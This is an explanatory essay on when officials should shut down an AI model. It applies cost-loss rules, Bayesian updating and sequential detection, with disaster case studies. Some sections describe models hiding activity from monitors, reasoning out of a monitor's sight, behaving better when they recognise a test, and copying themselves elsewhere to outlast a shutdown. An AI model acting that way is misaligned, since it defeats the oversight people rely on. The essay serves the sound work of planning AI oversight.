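Keeping people away for years added to the cost. *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017) weighed the cost of relocation against the value of the life expectancy it saved, and judged it unjustified for all 160,000 people. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues define relocation as a long-term or permanent move, so their result does not settle whether people should have left in the first days. Even if an emergency action is right at first, continuing it can become too expensive.

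### Why lost revenue is not the social cost

An AI shutdown would cost society the value of the work the models would have done, minus the cost of running them. The easiest figure to find is the developer's revenue, which gives a useful indication of scale. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. Society would not lose that amount if the company's models went offline, because customers who cannot buy the service keep their money.

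Suppose a customer pays $100 for work that is worth $300 to them and costs the developer $40 in computing. The loss from a shutdown depends on whether the customer can turn to another model. In the second column, a rival charges the same price, has the same costs and does work worth $280 to the customer.

| | No substitute | Rival model available |
|---|---|---|
| Customer loses | $200 | $20 |
| Developer loses | $60 | $60 |
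| Rival gains | $0 | $60 |
| Society loses | $260 | $20 |

If the same proportions applied to all $185 million of daily revenue, a shutdown would cost society about $480 million a day without substitutes and $37 million a day with them. A week-long shutdown would cost $3.4 billion or $260 million. In the earlier invented case, where the shutdown averts $150 billion of damage, the threshold would be about 2.2% without substitutes and 0.17% with them. An official needs to know how easily users can switch as well as how much they spend.

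A shutdown would also harm people who are not the developer's customers, such as a patient whose hospital loses a diagnostic tool, or a shopper whose bank card stops working because an AI agent was managing the bank's servers. If a security team uses the model to find intruders, a shutdown could also help attackers. These losses belong in C, although they won't appear in any company's accounts.

### Evidence from outages

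Large outages give some idea of what users lose when software stops abruptly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It estimated that healthcare companies lost the most, nearly $2 billion. These figures come from a model rather than a survey of actual losses, and they omit smaller firms and public services.

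CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million. A developer that hosts its own AI model could probably restore it faster, since it would not need to visit every user's machine, but agents that stopped halfway through a task could leave work for people to sort out.

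Tully and colleagues (2025, JAMA Network Open) examined internet scans of 2,232 US hospitals and found signs of disruption at 759 of them on the day of the CrowdStrike failure. About a fifth of the affected services were directly involved in patient care. The researchers could not confirm from the scans that CrowdStrike caused each disruption, and they did not measure harm to patients.

Loss estimates for the same outage can differ widely. After a fault disrupted Amazon's cloud services for about 15 hours in October 2025, the risk-modelling company CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. That range excludes losses at uninsured firms and losses from interruptions too short for a claim.

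The best evidence on taking away an AI model by official order comes from spring 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, fell by around 50% in the first two business days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that early version with an analysis of more than 36,000 users, which compared changes in output in Italy with those in other European countries over the same period.

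The new results were much less alarming. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the study found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but that programmers resolved fewer issues, such as bug reports. An official who had relied on the first estimate would have badly overstated the harm.

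A shutdown now would probably do more harm than Italy's did in 2023. A programmer who lost ChatGPT then could write the code by hand, but a company that has since handed whole processes to AI agents may have nobody ready to take over. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a survey in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI reported at least moderate use of agents.

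### Lowering the cost in advance

Jackson argues that the damage from AI disruption depends more on how companies deploy models than on how developers build them. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) says organisations need a plan for a shutdown. The most helpful arrangements could be a fallback to an earlier model, a period of notice, and exemptions for critical users such as hospitals.

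The table applies them to the invented case from the previous section, where a week's shutdown costs $3 billion and averts half of a $300 billion loss. Notice and exemptions both reduce the loss averted because they let the suspect model keep running for longer or in more places.

| Arrangement | Cost of shutdown | Loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $150 billion | 2.0% |
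| Fallback to an earlier model | $1.5 billion | $150 billion | 1.0% |
| Twelve hours' notice | $2.4 billion | $135 billion | 1.8% |
| Exemption for critical users | $2.1 billion | $120 billion | 1.75% |
| All three | $0.9 billion | $108 billion | 0.8% |

An arrangement lowers the threshold only if it cuts the cost by a larger proportion than the loss averted. If twelve hours' notice let the system copy itself elsewhere, and the shutdown then averted only $75 billion in losses, the threshold would rise to 3.2%. Giving notice therefore suits a slow-moving danger, or an accidental fault that will not change because of the warning.

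Exemptions need similar care. A hospital might, at little risk, keep using the model to read scans on a computer with no outside connection. Security teams are a harder case because they may need the model most during an attack, but they also give it access to many sensitive systems. A second model from another developer would usually be safer for them than an exemption.

The fallback can also fail. The earlier model might share the fault that prompted the shutdown, or run on the same compromised computers. A rival's service could slow down or fail if millions of new users arrived within an hour, as Houston's roads did under evacuation traffic. Some companies that an order doesn't cover might also disconnect their models out of fear, as the nursing homes outside Fukushima's compulsory zone evacuated. Reserving capacity for hospitals and other critical users, and saying clearly who does not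 need to act, would reduce both the harm from overload and the number of unnecessary disconnections.

Preparation costs money every year, even if a shutdown never comes. If a fallback would save $1.5 billion in a shutdown and the chance of one is 10% a year, the fallback is worth up to $150 million a year, and more if it also helps in ordinary outages. Companies will probably spend less, because much of the saving would go to other people.

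Governments could require critical users to have fallback plans, but written plans are not enough. Nomura and colleagues note that in 2006, 54 of Fukushima's 59 municipalities reported having evacuation strategies for elderly people. Five years later, some nursing homes in Minamisoma evacuated without coordinating with the prefecture. Regulators would learn more by asking a hospital to work for a day without its usual AI model than by reading its plan.

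## Turning ambiguous signals into a probability

The cost-loss rule sets how probable an attack must be to justify a shutdown, but security reports rarely include a probability. An official has to estimate one using Bayes' rule, which combines how often such reports turn out to be serious with how strongly the new evidence points to danger.

### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The rule is then a single multiplication:

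odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The AI model is logging in to outside computers with credentials nobody gave it. Suppose, again using invented figures, that one in 1,000 security alerts about AI models concerns a model that is about to cause the $300 billion loss. Unexplained credentials turn up in 80% of those cases and in 2% of the harmless ones, where the cause is mostly badly configured tests. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 2, or 40, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 40:999, a probability of about 3.85%.

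Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 alerts, 100 would be real. Unexplained credentials would appear in 80 of those and in 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless alerts. The official's alert is one of these 2,078, of which 80 are real.

A probability of 3.85% is above the 2% threshold for a shutdown, but just below the 3.9% threshold that includes the trust lost in a false alarm. An official who counts lost trust should therefore wait. With the earlier cost figures, the expected cost of waiting is about $110 million lower than that of a shutdown, but both are more than $11 billion. When the probability is this close to the threshold, the wrong choice adds little to the expected cost, so a long debate about small differences in the estimate isn't worth the time.

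The base rate deserves more attention, because for AI nobody knows it well. If it could be ten times lower or higher than 1 in 1,000, the answer changes completely:

| Base rate | Probability after the signal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.85% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |

The official doesn't need an exact base rate, however. With a likelihood ratio of 40, the probability passes 2% whenever the base rate is above about 1 in 2,000, so the experts only have to judge whether the base rate is probably above or below that figure. They also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they take the base rate from past alerts about unexplained credentials, it already reflects the credentials, so they should not also multiply by 40.

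The likelihood ratio can be wrong too. If unexplained credentials turned up in 4% of harmless cases instead of 2%, the probability would fall to 1.96%, just under the threshold. Errors in the rate for real attacks matter less. Even if every real attack involved unexplained credentials, the probability would rise only to 4.8%. Harmless cases are plentiful, so an emergency office could improve its estimate of the more important rate by counting how often ordinary tests leave unexplained credentials behind.

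### Signals that share a cause

Suppose a second alarm now detects unusual network traffic, which also appears in 80% of real cases and 2% of harmless ones. Multiplying the odds by 40 again would raise the probability to 62%, but this is correct only if the signals are independent among both real and harmless cases. For harmless cases, this means that those with unexplained credentials are no more likely than the rest to show unusual traffic. The same must hold for real cases.

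One badly configured test could easily produce both alarms. If half of the harmless cases with unexplained credentials also show unusual traffic, compared with 90% of the real ones, the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the probability rises to 6.7% rather than 62%. If the second alarm is just another program reading the same log entry, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 3.85%.

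Three agencies that all heard the same briefing from the developer also count as one source. An official who receives several worrying reports should ask where each came from before treating them as confirmation of one another.

### La Soufrière, 1976

The 1975–77 volcanic crisis on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe shows how much trouble ambiguous signals can cause. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs it almost day by day. All five of La Soufrière's eruptions since 1690 had been steam explosions, which throw out old rock. People feared a magmatic eruption, in which new molten rock reaches the surface, as had happened with terrible results at Mount Pelée, on nearby Martinique, in 1902.

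La Soufrière normally produced about 15 small earthquakes a month. The number began to rise in July 1975, and in November Michel Feuillard, the head of the local observatory, warned the prefect that an eruption might follow. The prefect, who represented the French government on the island, asked for an evacuation plan. In March 1976 instruments recorded 607 earthquakes, and residents felt 22 of them.

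On 8 July the volcano exploded unexpectedly, and ash darkened the area for 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Almost all of them returned within two weeks.

The scientists disagreed about what the volcano would do next. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the IPGP, a Paris research institute, arrived on 13 July. He saw no magma and expected clear warning signs before any major eruption. Tazieff soon left for Ecuador. On 10 August, John Tomblin, a volcanologist from Trinidad, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption.

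Two days later, scientists reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh glass. Volcanic glass forms when magma cools quickly, so fresh glass would mean that new magma was close to the surface. Robert Brousse, who led the government's scientific committee, warned that an eruption could be imminent. On 15 August Brousse, Feuillard and Tomblin told officials that the process was irreversible, and the prefect ordered everyone out of the danger zone. About 33,600 people had left since 12 August, and another 40,000 left by nine that evening, with no injuries. About 2,000 refused to go. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

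Tazieff came back on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. A day later, an explosion at the volcano injured him while he was at the summit with several colleagues. He still said that people could safely return to work during the day. Meanwhile, a new analysis put the share of magmatic glass in the latest ash at 85%.

The reports of fresh glass turned out to be wrong. In September, Los Alamos National Laboratory found none in the July ash, and the IPGP's director, Claude Allègre, told the prefect that there was no fresh glass. The explosions had probably dug up pumice from an eruption in about 1530. If so, the second report did not independently confirm the first, because both teams could have mistaken the same old pumice for fresh glass.

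The prefect began reopening parts of the zone in September. In mid-November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation, judged the remaining risk low and recommended that people return. The evacuation ended on 15 December. La Soufrière had 26 explosions before it went quiet in March 1977, but there was no magmatic eruption and nobody died. The evacuation cost about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates.

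Much of the scientists' quarrel had taken place in public. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) describes a debate between a few strongly opinionated experts who offered opposing "truths" when officials needed to know how uncertain the evidence was. Some islanders still think the evacuation was unnecessary. The IPGP's scientific board dismissed Tazieff from his post in late October, just as the evidence was beginning to support him.

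### What the evidence supported

Tazieff was right that no magmatic eruption was coming, but that doesn't make the evacuation a bad decision. Hincks and colleagues used a Bayesian network to estimate what the evidence justified at each stage. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Theirs connects hidden processes, such as rising magma, to ten things people could observe in 1976, including earthquakes, gas and glass. Given the observations, it calculates the probability of each outcome over the next three months.

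| Time | Probability of a magmatic eruption within three months | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 1975 to early July 1976 | Very probably under 1% | Earthquakes rising to about 45 times the normal rate |
| 9 July 1976 | About 30% | First explosion the day before |
| 13 August | Slightly lower | Two days before the full evacuation order |
| 31 August | About 40% | Reports of fresh glass, with every other sign present or elevated |
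| After November | Lower, but still above the level before July | Fewer earthquakes, no sign of magma |

The 30% is a median and the 40% is a mean, so some of the apparent rise may come from the change of measure. At the end of August, no eruption was still the most likely outcome, at about 50%.

These probabilities easily support the evacuation. They are far above Marzocchi and Woo's 10% threshold for Vesuvius. If an eruption would have killed one in ten of the 73,600 evacuees had they stayed, the same share as at Vesuvius, then at a 40% chance of eruption the evacuation would have saved about 2,900 lives on average, at roughly $116,000 each. Even on Tomblin's lower estimate, it would have cost about $370,000 per life. Hincks and colleagues call the decision rational and defensible.

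The probabilities do not support what the prefect said. A 1 in 10,000 chance that nothing would happen is very far from 50%. The prefect could have ordered the same evacuation while saying that an eruption was less likely than not, and islanders would have had less reason to feel misled.

Reports of fresh glass had a decisive influence in 1976, but they probably should not have. The network already gave a probability of about 30% in July, before anyone had reported fresh glass. An official who had relied on all the evidence could still have defended the decision to act when the glass evidence was discredited in September.

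The network has its own weaknesses. Its probabilities come from seven volcanologists who met in 2007 and knew how the crisis had ended. Hincks and colleagues admit the group could not fully return to the thinking of 1976, and suspect some of the estimates are too high. A year of escalating earthquakes barely changed the network's probabilities. Just before the explosion of 8 July, its probability of even a steam eruption was no more than about 7%.

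Base rates were especially hard to estimate. For a magmatic eruption with no warning signs, the network's median was about 1 in 100 billion, and its upper estimate was about 1 in a million. Hincks and colleagues warn against taking such figures literally. Volcanologists were this uncertain even with thousands of years of deposits to study, so an AI expert who offers a precise base rate for a catastrophe deserves some suspicion.

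### Event trees

Tomblin's estimate is an example of an event tree, which divides a possible disaster into steps and gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the 25% chance of magma by the 50% chance of a large eruption if magma was present gives an overall chance of 12.5%. The tree also shows why it was worth finding out whether magma was present: proof that it was would have raised the estimate to 50%, and proof that it wasn't would have reduced it almost to zero.

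An official could draw a similar tree for the AI model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the logins are not part of a test, a 40% chance that the model is preparing an attack if they aren't, and a 50% chance that such an attack would cause the full loss. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance of the full loss. That is close to the 3.85% from Bayes' rule, but the agreement is reassuring only if the two estimates rely on different evidence.

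A tree gives too low a figure if it leaves out a route to disaster. For example, it might omit the possibility that criminals have taken over the model and are using the credentials themselves. If that adds 1 percentage point, the total is 5%, which is above both thresholds. Before relying on a low figure, the official should ask somebody who didn't draw the tree what is missing.

Trees work well for events that happen in sequence. A network is better when one hidden cause produces several signals, because it can record that the signals are related instead of counting them as independent. Hincks and colleagues note that the arithmetic is much the same for both.

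### Asking experts

Both methods need probabilities that nobody has measured, so experts have to estimate most of them. If a committee talks until it agrees, the most senior or confident member may decide the answer. To avoid this, structured expert elicitation has the experts discuss the evidence together but write down their estimates separately. A facilitator then combines the estimates by a fixed rule. For each question, each expert gives a middle estimate, a low estimate that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

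The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts' estimates. The experts also answer test questions whose answers the facilitator knows. A good expert's ranges should contain the true answer about nine times in ten. Experts get more weight if their ranges pass this test and are also narrow enough to be useful. Those whose ranges often miss get little or no weight, however eminent they are.

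The weights can change a decision. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI attack at 1%, 3% and 20%. A simple average is 8%, which would justify a shutdown under either threshold. If the experts instead get weights of 60%, 35% and 5% based on their answers to the test questions, the average falls to about 2.7%, below the 3.9% threshold.

Willy Aspinall, one of the volcanologists who worked on the Guadeloupe study, brought Cooke's method to volcanic crises. Scientists used it many times on Montserrat in 1995 and 1996, after the Soufrière Hills volcano began to erupt. According to Hincks and colleagues, a well-targeted elicitation takes about an hour, including the test questions, and the analysis takes another. That is fast enough for an AI emergency with a lead time of twelve hours, but not for one that unfolds in minutes. Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues later used expert elicitation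 to build a network for the same volcano (*Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*). It combines the volcano's long-term behaviour with current monitoring, much as Bayes' rule combines a base rate with a signal.

Elicitation doesn't remove disagreement. In the Guadeloupe exercise, shallow earthquakes were the most informative sign of an eruption. But four of the seven experts thought such earthquakes were very likely even if deep magma was disturbing the groundwater without rising, while the other three thought this much less likely, so they disagreed about how often the best signal would be a false positive. Hincks and colleagues left this disagreement unresolved and gave all seven experts equal weight, because the group was small and its members had different specialisms. An official should hear about a split like this, since the average alone would hide it.

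Cooke's method would be harder to apply to AI because there are few past catastrophes to write test questions about. A facilitator could ask about smaller incidents instead, such as how many of last year's unexplained logins turned out to be tests. The developer's engineers should take part, since they know the system best, but they should not be the only experts. The facilitator should also keep the experts' disagreements out of the press during the emergency. *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises*, from the volcanologists' international association, warns that public disputes and unshared data can seriously distract from humanitarian work.

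### Warning signs for AI

Volcanologists at least agree on what to measure. For AI, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven indicators, adapted from the methods that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. An indicator is something that might signal a loss of control, and a documented real case of it is called an indication.

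The indications determine a warning level. Above Level 0, which is normal operation, there are five:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
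| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures failing and harm at scale |

These levels would give officials and engineers a shared vocabulary, but they are not probabilities. They mostly describe how much evidence exists about AI systems in general, so they are more useful for choosing a base rate than for judging a specific warning. The Institute for Security and Technology has already found all seven indicators across experiments, research and real use. That seems to put the world at Level 2 or higher, whether or not any particular model is dangerous.

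A single action might also satisfy the rule about three indicators in one case. A model that hides a file from its operator might count as scheming, deceiving and preserving itself. An official who treated these as three independent signals would make the same mistake as one who counted a single log entry three times.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to turn such evidence into probabilities. The networks would combine test results, reports of real attacks and expert opinion, and the paper illustrates the idea with AI-assisted phishing. It also criticises AI companies' safety frameworks for treating a model as risky above a certain level of capability and safe below it, and for using vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant".

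Such a network can start with an expert's guess and improve as data arrive. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating the guess as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert says that 2% of harmless alerts involve unexplained credentials, and we weight that opinion as one in 50 cases. If an audit of 50 more harmless alerts finds unexplained credentials in three, the combined figure is four in 100, or 4%. This change is enough to lower the probability in the invented case to just below the 2% threshold.

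The proposal is not yet ready for use in an emergency. Nobody has a set of past catastrophes to check such a network against, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it would go out of date unless researchers regularly revised its structure as well as its numbers. Security companies may also exaggerate threats to increase demand, so their reports could bias the network. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted known incidents, such as a 2025 campaign in which a criminal used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations. An emergency office could begin with a small network for the few kinds of alert it sees most often, because it would soon find out whether those estimates were accurate.

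### When the monitors are quiet

The absence of an alarm is also evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how far it should lower the probability of danger. Suppose the official has the 3.85% estimate and uses a separate monitoring system to check what the model has been doing. The monitor would raise an alarm in 80% of dangerous cases and 2% of harmless ones, independently of the credentials, and it raises none. That result is about five times as likely with a harmless model as with a dangerous one, so the probability of danger falls to 0.8%. The official can reasonably leave the model running.

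Now suppose the model can hide what it is doing, so the monitor catches only 20% of dangerous cases. A dangerous model is then almost as likely as a harmless one to trigger no alarm, so the probability falls only to 3.2%, which is still above the 2% threshold. The monitor's report is identical in both cases, so the official can't interpret it without knowing how well the monitor catches models like this one.

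Many AI monitors are models that read another model's actions and written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as promising but imperfect, and warns that it may not keep working. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than it had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which could leave important steps out of the text a monitor reads.

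Pre-release tests have a similar problem if a model can recognise them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often on one task when a line in the instructions said the task was part of a behavioural test. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

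A model that triggers few alarms isn't necessarily dangerous. Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, and either change would reduce the number of alarms. Volcanologists on Montserrat faced the same ambiguity. A fall in sulphur dioxide could mean that the volcano was calming down, or that gas had become trapped and an explosion was more likely.

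The best remedy is to find out what the monitor misses. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, so an emergency office should not accept a developer's figure of 80% without seeing how the developer obtained it. Independent testers could plant examples of dangerous behaviour that look as much like ordinary work as possible, and count how many the monitor catches. In the case of the unexplained credentials, the official should also ask the outside companies for their own access records. The model may be able to influence what its developer sees, but altering the records of every company it had logged in to would be harder.

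## Acting now or waiting for better information

The official whose AI model is using unexplained credentials could wait a day before deciding whether to shut it down, since the developer hopes to know more tomorrow. Waiting may bring better information, but it uses up lead time, and a shutdown tomorrow may avert less harm than one today.

### A two-stage example

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 5% chance of happening and would do $100 billion of damage. A week's shutdown costs $4 billion and, if ordered today, would avert 90% of that damage. Acting today costs $4 billion plus a 5% chance of losing the remaining $10 billion, or $4.5 billion on average. Never acting costs $5 billion on average, so a shutdown today is slightly better under the ordinary cost-loss rule.

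Suppose that a report due tomorrow will settle whether the attack is coming. There is a 95% chance that it shows no attack is coming, in which case there is no cost. Otherwise the official orders a late shutdown. If that still averts half of the damage, the remaining damage and the $4 billion shutdown cost $54 billion in total. At a 5% chance, the expected cost of waiting is $2.7 billion, so waiting is much better than acting today. If a late shutdown averts only 10% of the damage, the total is $94 billion and the expected cost is $4.7 billion, so the official should act today.

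To find the break-even point, let r₁ be the share of the loss that acting now averts and r₂ the share that acting later averts. Waiting is cheaper when

p[C + (1 − r₂)L] < C + p(1 − r₁)L

which simplifies to

p(r₁ − r₂)L < (1 − p)C

The left side is the average extra damage from the delay, and the right side is the average saving from not shutting down a harmless model. Here the saving is $3.8 billion, and the two sides are equal when r₂ is 14%.

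That figure is low because the model is harmless 19 times out of 20. If the chance of an attack were 30%, the official should wait only if a late shutdown would still avert about 81% of the damage. Waiting is therefore most useful when the evidence is barely strong enough to justify acting.

Few reports are completely reliable. The table shows what happens if the official waits for an imperfect report and shuts the model down only if that report justifies it.

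| Dangerous models the report catches | Harmless models it wrongly flags | Average cost of waiting if a late shutdown averts 50% | Share a late shutdown must avert for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $2.7 billion | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | $3.3 billion | 24% |
| 80% | 20% | $3.9 billion | 36% |
| 60% | 40% | $5.0 billion | 71% |

In the last row, an alarming report raises the probability of an attack to only about 7%. A late shutdown that averts half of the damage is justified only if the probability is at least 8%, so the official still would not order one, and waiting for the report would not have helped. Before agreeing to wait, the official should ask the developer what tomorrow's findings could be and whether any of them would change the decision.

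### When to stop collecting evidence

Evidence often arrives a little at a time, and the official has to decide again after each piece. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for this problem, which let munitions inspectors stop as soon as the results were clear enough. It multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far. If α is the acceptable chance of flagging a harmless model and β the acceptable chance of missing a dangerous one, the official declares danger when

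LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ ≥ (1 − β)/α

and declares the model safe when the product falls to β/(1 − α). Between the two limits, the official keeps watching.

Suppose a monitor labels each hour of the model's activity as suspicious or clean. It labels 80% of a dangerous model's hours suspicious, and 20% of a harmless model's, so a suspicious hour has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a clean hour has a ratio of 1/4. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the limits are 90 and about 0.1. The official therefore declares danger once suspicious hours outnumber clean ones by four, and safety once clean hours outnumber suspicious ones by two.

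Wald's test assumes that the observations are independent, that the official knows how often each kind of model looks suspicious, and that the model has been dangerous or harmless all along. When these assumptions hold, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But the test has no deadline, and conventional error rates can make an official wait far too long. If the chance of attack starts at 5%, a lead of four suspicious hours raises it to 93%, but a single suspicious hour raises it to 17%, well above the 8% that would justify the late shutdown. The official should set the limits according to how much harm each of the two errors would do.

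A model can also start out harmless and become dangerous, for instance when criminals take it over. Wald's test copes badly with this because a long clean record counts against the new evidence. Quickest-detection rules are designed to notice such a change soon after it happens. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score:

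Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log LRₙ)

In the hourly example, with a suitable scale, each suspicious hour adds one point to the score and each clean hour removes one. The score can't fall below zero, so a week of clean hours doesn't offset suspicious hours that come later. The official raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

| Alarm at a score of | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a change |
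|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 days | 4.5 hours |
| 4 | 23 days | 6.1 hours |
| 5 | 94 days | 7.8 hours |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms about four times rarer and delays detection by less than two hours. That delay is worthwhile if the harm takes days to develop, but all three settings are too slow for harm that takes an hour. CUSUM assumes independent observations and known rates of suspicious hours before and after the change, but makes no assumption about when the change will come.

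The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev's rule adds a base rate. It assumes a known chance ρ that the change happens in any given hour, and updates the odds that it has already happened:

oddsₙ = LRₙ × (oddsₙ₋₁ + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The official acts when the resulting probability passes a fixed limit. Two suspicious hours in a row raise it from zero to 17% if ρ is 1 in 100, but only to 2% if ρ is 1 in 1,000. Shiryaev's rule is optimal if every hour of delay does equal harm. AI incidents may not fit that assumption, because a model could do no harm for several hours and then copy itself elsewhere in a few minutes.

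All these rules also fail if a dangerous model can imitate a harmless one, because the 80% figure would then be wrong. They are probably most useful for accidental faults and common, low-level incidents, where an emergency office can measure the rates.

### The value of waiting for a hurricane forecast

Researchers have used the tracks of past hurricanes to estimate the value of waiting. Forecasts improve quickly as a storm approaches. The circle with a two-thirds chance of containing the storm's centre had a radius of 179 nautical miles three days ahead, 124 two days ahead and 69 one day ahead, according to the US National Hurricane Center's figures for 2007 (Kim and Bickel, 2008, *Roads or Radar*).

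Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, replaced the usual choice between preparing and not preparing with a choice between preparing now and waiting. As Lederer (2008) describes in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, they divided the Atlantic into one-degree squares and tracked how 538 storms from 1950 to 2002 moved between squares every six hours. From this they calculated, for each storm position, the average cost of waiting six more hours and deciding again. A decision-maker, such as a commander with ships in port at Norfolk, Virginia, should prepare only when waiting costs at least as much as preparing now. In their model, preparing in time cost a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and preparing late cost more.

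This saved up to 6% for Norfolk and up to 8% for Galveston, Texas, compared with applying the ordinary cost-loss rule every six hours. The savings were largest when preparations took 24 to 60 hours. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about 25%, while strikes on unprepared targets rose slightly.

These savings are much smaller than in the two-stage example, where waiting for a conclusive report cut the average cost by 40%. One more forecast rarely settles where a hurricane will go, and late preparation is expensive. The model also predicts storms only from past tracks, so its forecasts are less accurate than those officials use. For an official who expects only routine updates on an AI incident, the benefit of waiting is probably modest too.

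An early conference paper by Regnier and Harr, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, gives a simple version of the rule:

prepare if C < pL − value of waiting

In the two-stage example, a shutdown today averts $4.5 billion of damage on average. This figure replaces pL because the shutdown is imperfect. If a late shutdown averts half of the damage, waiting reduces the $5 billion cost of never acting to $2.7 billion, so it is worth $2.3 billion. Subtracting this from $4.5 billion leaves $2.2 billion, which is less than the $4 billion cost of a shutdown, so the official should wait. If a late shutdown averts only 10% of the damage, waiting is worth $0.3 billion. That leaves $4.2 billion, which is more than the cost, so the official should act.

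Long preparation times also make false alarms unavoidable. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) used historical hurricane tracks to model evacuations from the Atlantic coast. If officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. Reducing the lead time they need from 72 to 48 hours could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. Similarly, if an AI emergency office could carry out shutdowns faster, it could wait for better evidence before ordering one.

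### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

The eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia killed more than 23,000 people after officials decided to wait. Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano, and an eruption can melt enough ice to cause lahars, which are fast flows of water, rock and volcanic debris. In 1845 a lahar killed about 1,000 people and crossed the land where the town of Armero was later built.

Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia, became restless in late 1984. John Tomblin, who had also advised officials during the Guadeloupe crisis, inspected it for the United Nations in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan. In July, scientists installed four seismographs, which recorded 5 to 20 earthquakes a day in August. According to the National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, Colombia's geological institute, INGEOMINAS, said such earthquakes had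 accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide, which probably means that about one such episode in four came with a large eruption.

INGEOMINAS completed a preliminary hazard map on 7 October. Its report gave a 100% chance of catastrophic lahars if Ruiz erupted. The map and a November revision both predicted that the lahars would engulf all of Armero. Local civil defence offices displayed the maps on their walls.

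Many politicians did not accept that the danger was so great. Members of Congress criticised INGEOMINAS and Civil Defense, the national emergency agency, for efforts that might scare the public. The National Research Council's study team found no evidence that they had. Civil Defense counted the people at risk, bought radios and sent volunteers to the towns, but the volunteers lacked detailed information about lahars. On 12 November, geologists at the summit saw no clear signs of an imminent explosion.

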